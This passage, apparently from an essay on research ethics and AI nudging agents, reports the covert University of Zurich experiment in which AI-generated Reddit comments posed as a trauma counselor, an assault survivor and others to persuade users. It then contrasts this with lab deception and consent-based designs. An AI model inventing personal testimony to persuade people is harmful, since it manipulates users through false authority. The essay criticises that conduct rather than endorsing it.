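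The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the programmer Willison describes how a University of Zurich team posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The team wanted to measure whether the replies changed people's minds. Researchers read each comment before posting it, to screen out harmful or unethical content.

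This screening didn't stop the accounts from inventing personal histories. They posted more than a thousand comments, some written as a trauma counselor, a survivor of sexual assault or a Black opponent of the Black Lives Matter movement, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers also lied in their instructions to the AI models, stating that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, iAfrica reports.

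In a draft of their findings, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed, and that users never raised concerns that an AI might have written them. The persuasion result is hard to interpret because an invented survivor or counselor has an authority that most honest commenters can't claim. The accounts may have persuaded people partly through false testimony rather than better arguments.

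The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. They told the community in April 2025 and complained to the university. Critics objected to the lack of informed consent, among other things, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level," Retraction Watch later reported. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the researchers.

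The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan a year earlier. A university spokeswoman quoted by Ho (2025) described the study as one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. It was the only one of the four with AI bots, according to Swissinfo. The committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't legally binding, the university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

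The university at first defended its approval, but it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The researchers decided not to publish their results. These penalties came after the deception had ended. They may deter other researchers, but they did not help the people who had already confided in or argued with an invented counselor.

### Deception in the laboratory

Psychologists also deceive people in laboratories, often with the approval of an ethics board. Weber and Murnighan's confederates posed as ordinary participants, and Makovi and colleagues told some people that their human partners were machines. The usual justification is that participants agreed to take part in a study, the stakes are small, and the researchers explain the deception in a debriefing. Participants can often withdraw their data at that point.

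The Reddit users hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. They had come for a real argument, sometimes about painful subjects, and had no reason to suspect that a stranger's story was part of a study. The moderators' announcement served as a late debriefing, but it couldn't replace consent, and anyone who had read a thread and left the forum may never have heard about it. Swissinfo compares the case with a Facebook study that drew similar criticism in 2014, in which the company covertly altered thousands of users' newsfeeds to see how their moods changed.

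Laboratory deception can cause problems even after debriefing, because people who learn that researchers lied to them may distrust the instructions in the next experiment. Experimental economists often rule out deception for this reason. Such distrust would matter especially in a public goods game, where the results depend on what people believe about each other.

Researchers could test a nudging agent without either kind of deception. They could tell volunteers that some players may be programs, put the agent in only some groups, and reveal which ones at the end. In an online community, members could vote on whether to host a trial for a few months. Some people would probably give less because they suspected a machine was present. But operators in the EU who follow Article 50 would face the same suspicion, so they usually couldn't achieve the effect measured in an experiment that hides the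 agent completely.
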